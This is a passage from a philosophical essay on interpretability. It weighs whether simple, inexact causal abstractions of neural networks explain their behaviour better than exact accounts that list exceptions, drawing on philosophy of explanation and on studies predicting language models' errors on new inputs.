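That is still a loss, since we usually want to say that systems make mistakes even when no one interferes with them. But using it as the reason to prefer the original circuit begs the question, because the two circuits disagree about whether the network makes a mistake about 0 and 0.005 or correctly detects that they are close.

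Philosophers call a similar difficulty the disjunction problem. If a state occurs in response to X and sometimes to Y, it may represent X and sometimes be wrong, or it may represent "X or Y" and always be right. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that misrepresentation is possible if a belief's content only has to be positively correlated with the belief. They also identify conditions under which natural selection would favour a belief about X over one about "X or Y". For the modified network, correlation allows for error but gives no basis for choosing between the circuits, because the state (0, 0) is positively correlated with both equality and closeness. The network also has no evolutionary history that could favour one over the other.

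### Idealization and its critics

Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that such idealizations work when what they get wrong makes no difference to what is being explained. A textbook explanation of why a gas's pressure rises when its volume falls may assume that the molecules never collide with one another. They do collide, but the collisions don't affect the result, and the false assumption is a way of indicating this.

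The original circuit doesn't qualify on this ground because it ignores the sizes of gaps, which change the answer in the exceptions. Strevens also allows a model to give up some accuracy if it gains enough generality. This helps the circuit more, because the circuit also applies to networks with other thresholds.

Researchers often hope for this generality in trained networks without having shown it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of which claims about one model's mechanisms will carry over to another. A researcher who gives up accuracy for generality should therefore show that the simple model also describes other networks.

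Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that the world is too complex for one model to capture every influence on an event, so scientists use false assumptions to bring out the causal pattern that interests them. A researcher interested in how the network compares relations could reasonably ignore the gap ratio, but one who wants to know when the network fails could not. On this view, which explanation is better depends on the researcher's purpose. This supports using the circuit, but not the claim that it is the better explanation for everyone.

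A critic may reply that the more accurate causal account always explains more, and that people settle for less only because they lack time or patience. The version of Woodward's theory in Blanchard's *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (2020) gives the critic some support, though Blanchard doesn't draw this conclusion himself. It holds that a good explanation conveys accurate information about the conditions under which the outcome would have been different. For the input (0, 1, 0, 1), the original circuit wrongly implies that changing the second number to 200 would leave the original hand-built network's answer at "same", while the gap-size model correctly implies that the answer would change.

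Blanchard distinguishes this demand from the minimum requirement for an explanation. An explanation can be adequate even if it gives the wrong result under some interventions, as long as it correctly identifies at least one change that would have altered the outcome. The circuit does this for (0, 1, 0, 1), since making the first pair match would change the answer. So the circuit does explain the answer, though less well than the gap-size model.

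Blanchard also discusses a condition from Woodward's earlier work, that an explanation should draw *only* distinctions that matter to the outcome. The gap-size model violates it, because changing the first gap from 1 to 2 usually makes no difference. If we accept this condition, each model has a fault that the other lacks. But Woodward later dropped it, and without it the critic has a good case that the gap-size model is at least as good as the circuit on every input.

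The case is much weaker for a model that merely copies errors. Such a model is more accurate on the inputs researchers have already tested, but may be no more accurate on others.

### The cost of fifty exceptions

We can make this difference precise by measuring how much information each model needs. In an example that isn't from the literature, we use the original hand-built network with random gaps between 0 and 1 and collect 10,000 inputs on which both pairs mismatch. The circuit predicts "same" for all of them, but about one in 199 is an exception, so we assume there are 50 exceptions.

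One can make the circuit exact by adding a list of the exceptions. The number of ways to choose 50 cases out of 10,000 is about 2⁴⁵⁰, so it takes about 450 bits to specify the right ones. (Naming one case takes about 13.3 bits, or 664 bits for all 50. The order of the list doesn't matter, which saves about 214.)

The alternative is the rule that the answer is "different" if one gap is more than 199 times the other. The rule's length depends on the language we state it in. If there are about 1,000 quantities we could have used, picking out the ratio of the gaps takes 10 bits. Picking a whole-number threshold up to about 1,000 takes another 10, so the rule is roughly 20 bits long. A language without a word for "gap" would need a definition, but only once, however many cases there are.

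| Account of the 10,000 answers | Bits needed for the exceptions | Errors expected on 10,000 new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit, with its errors recorded separately | 450 | about 50 |
| Circuit with the list built in | 450 | about 50 |
| Circuit with the gap-ratio rule | 20 | 0 |

Adding the list to the circuit saves no bits, because the list takes 450 bits whether we count it as part of the model or as a record of the model's mistakes. The list also doesn't help with new inputs, because it contains only old ones. These are good reasons not to prefer an exact model just because it is exact.

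The gap-ratio rule is different because it compresses the exceptions, which is very unlikely to happen by luck. There are fewer than 2²¹ rules of 20 bits or less, but about 2⁴⁵⁰ possible sets of 50 exceptions. If the exceptions were scattered at random, the chance that any such rule would pick out exactly the right set would be less than one in 2⁴²⁹. A researcher who finds a rule this short has almost certainly found something about the network, if the language for writing rules was fixed beforehand.

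The network's weights determine even the exceptions that follow no short rule, and running the network predicts new ones. But the weights of a large network are a very long description. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, which take up about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. If listing the exceptions takes 450 bits for every 10,000 cases, the list would be shorter than the weights until there were about 44 billion cases. It is therefore often sensible to leave scattered exceptions as error, even though they are not random.

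The same reasoning applies to the modified network. The rival circuit there adds one number, 0.01, and correctly predicts what happens with any other gap below that size. It reproduces the network's mistakes with a rule rather than a list, and it is the better model for predicting answers. The simplicity argument favours the original circuit over a list of errors, but not over a short, accurate rule.

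### Why simple algorithms might predict well

Geiger and colleagues also give a reason to expect simple algorithms to work on new inputs. A system that has to generalize from limited data may do best by finding a compact solution, and there is evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn this way. If so, the short algorithm a researcher would write down may resemble the one the network has learned.

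This is a tendency at best. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same answers on the training data, one checking only whether there were as many opening as closing brackets and the other checking whether the brackets were properly nested. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of strings. The researchers then tested them on strings with equal numbers of each bracket but improper nesting, such as "))((()".

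Some models accepted these strings, as the counting rule requires, and others rejected them, as the nesting rule requires. A few single-layer models instead based their answers on whether the first bracket was an opening one. They can't have relied on this shortcut for the familiar strings, because it gets half of the unacceptable ones wrong. A standard technique that discourages large weights made counting more common in models with one or three layers but nesting more common in models with two, even though counting seems simpler. So we can't tell which algorithm a network has learned just by asking which seems simpler to us.

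The experiment also shows that a rule can fit a model extremely well without being the rule the model follows. On the familiar strings, the counting and nesting rules fit every model equally well, and only new inputs could show which one a model followed.

### Predicting a language model's errors

The best direct evidence that causal abstraction helps with new inputs comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). Huang, Tao and colleagues wanted to predict when an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 would answer correctly on five tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, judging whether a price lies in a given range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction. They made two altered versions of each task, for example by changing dollars to lira, adding typing errors or translating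 the prompt.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, treats a high-level algorithm as a standard and checks whether the model still follows it:

1. Using familiar inputs, the researchers find the part of the network that corresponds to a variable in the algorithm.
2. They run the network on a new input and record the state of that part.
3. They copy this state into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answered correctly.
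4. They check how often the resulting outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The more often they match, the more likely the model's answer to the new input is to be correct.

The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the altered tasks, counterfactual simulation scored highest in eight of ten cases and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

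On familiar prompts in the price task, a classifier trained on the network's state at the end of the prompt scored 0.955, higher than counterfactual simulation at 0.907. When the currency changed, the classifier fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. The classifier seems to have relied on features that happened to correlate with correct answers when prices were in dollars. The model's own confidence in its answers scored about the same as the classifier after the change, at 0.631.

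Knowing the causal variables didn't always help. With longer prompts for the instruction task, the model's confidence scored 0.931 and counterfactual simulation only 0.860. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the causal methods did no better than confidence. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions cover many subjects and have little in common except their format, so the algorithm describes only a small part of what the model does.

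They also found that the better a located variable fit the model, the better it generally predicted whether the model would answer correctly. This stopped being true as interchange intervention accuracy, the measure of fit, approached 100%. Some states in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

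This supports the use of inexact algorithms, but Huang and colleagues compared ways of locating variables and predicting errors. They didn't compare a simple algorithm with an exact one that copied the network's mistakes. The critic can also point out that, in their method, the algorithm supplies the standard, but researchers have to examine the network's internal states to learn whether a new input meets it.

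### Prediction without causation

If good predictions were enough for a good explanation, neither the exact causal account nor the simple one would have a special claim. Li and colleagues' bracket experiment shows that a feature can predict a model's behavior without causing it. In some models, they found parts whose attention to a bracket depended on whether closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. Models with such parts were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings.

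The researchers then removed these attention patterns by making the models attend equally to all earlier brackets. This made nesting less reliable in models with one type of pattern, as one would expect if the pattern helped to carry out the rule. In models with another type, it made nesting *more* reliable, which means the pattern was interfering with the rule it predicted.

Li and colleagues take an instrumentalist view, on which a scientific model needs to predict well but needn't describe real causes. They compare their method to genetics studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance. Such a model may be enough for someone who wants a warning about how a network will behave, but it doesn't provide an explanation in Woodward's sense, because a researcher who took the second pattern for a cause of nesting would be wrong about what happens when that pattern is removed. A defender of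 the simple model therefore also has to show that its variables have the right effects under intervention.

Predicting the failures of more capable models is also hard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting such failures a significant challenge for current interpretability. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition in which entrants predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem would also solve altered versions of it. In early trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained on internal states was right 58% of the time, and one that used signs of the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results leave much room for improvement, but they don't count against causal abstraction, because neither classifier used a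 high-level algorithm.

### When an exception calls for a better model

Researchers don't know in advance whether a trained network's exceptions follow a short rule, but they can look for one. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, GPT-2 small evaluated "(o1 and o2) or o3", and the hypothesis about its seventh layer failed in a regular pattern that depended on whether o1 and o2 were both true. A classifier could use this pattern to sort inputs it hadn't seen.

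The researchers therefore added a variable for "o1 and o2" to the high-level model and found a place in the network that matched it almost perfectly. An earlier place matched it only partly. When they sorted the inputs there in the same way, they found that this place depended on o1, another piece of the algorithm. Starting from a model with only the final answer, they recovered the whole structure in two rounds. They could also rule out a different algorithm, "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)", which always gives the same answers. If they had just copied the original failures into a list, the first hypothesis would have become exact, but they would have missed this structure. But the task was small and the researchers already knew its logical parts, so a language model's exceptions may be much harder to organize.

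Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, describe what such a correction adds. The generalization that high cholesterol causes heart disease has exceptions, because only the low-density kind is a major risk. Saying "high low-density cholesterol" tells us which cases the generalization applies to, without making it apply to more of them. They call this virtue guidance, and distinguish it from breadth, which means holding in more circumstances. The gap-ratio rule gives guidance about when two mismatches lead to "same", while a list gives it only for the cases listed.

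If the exceptions to a high-level model follow a short rule about gaps or truth values, a better high-level model can account for them. Step 4 of the critic's argument, that a full account must cite low-level detail, then doesn't follow, because the critic assumes that every correction is a reason to go down a level.

If the exceptions are scattered, they can be listed by input, without mentioning units or weights. Step 4 therefore depends on the further assumption that a full account must explain why those inputs are exceptions. That explanation will require the weights, but someone who rejects the assumption can keep the simple model and report its error rate.

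The critic's argument is strongest when exceptions follow a short rule that researchers can state only in terms of the network's internal states. Researchers who leave out that low-level detail lose the ability to predict new exceptions, as well as a list of past errors. The classifier that used Gemma's internal features, and picked out reliable inputs better than position in the list did, may be an example. But those features may track a property of the text that nobody has named yet.
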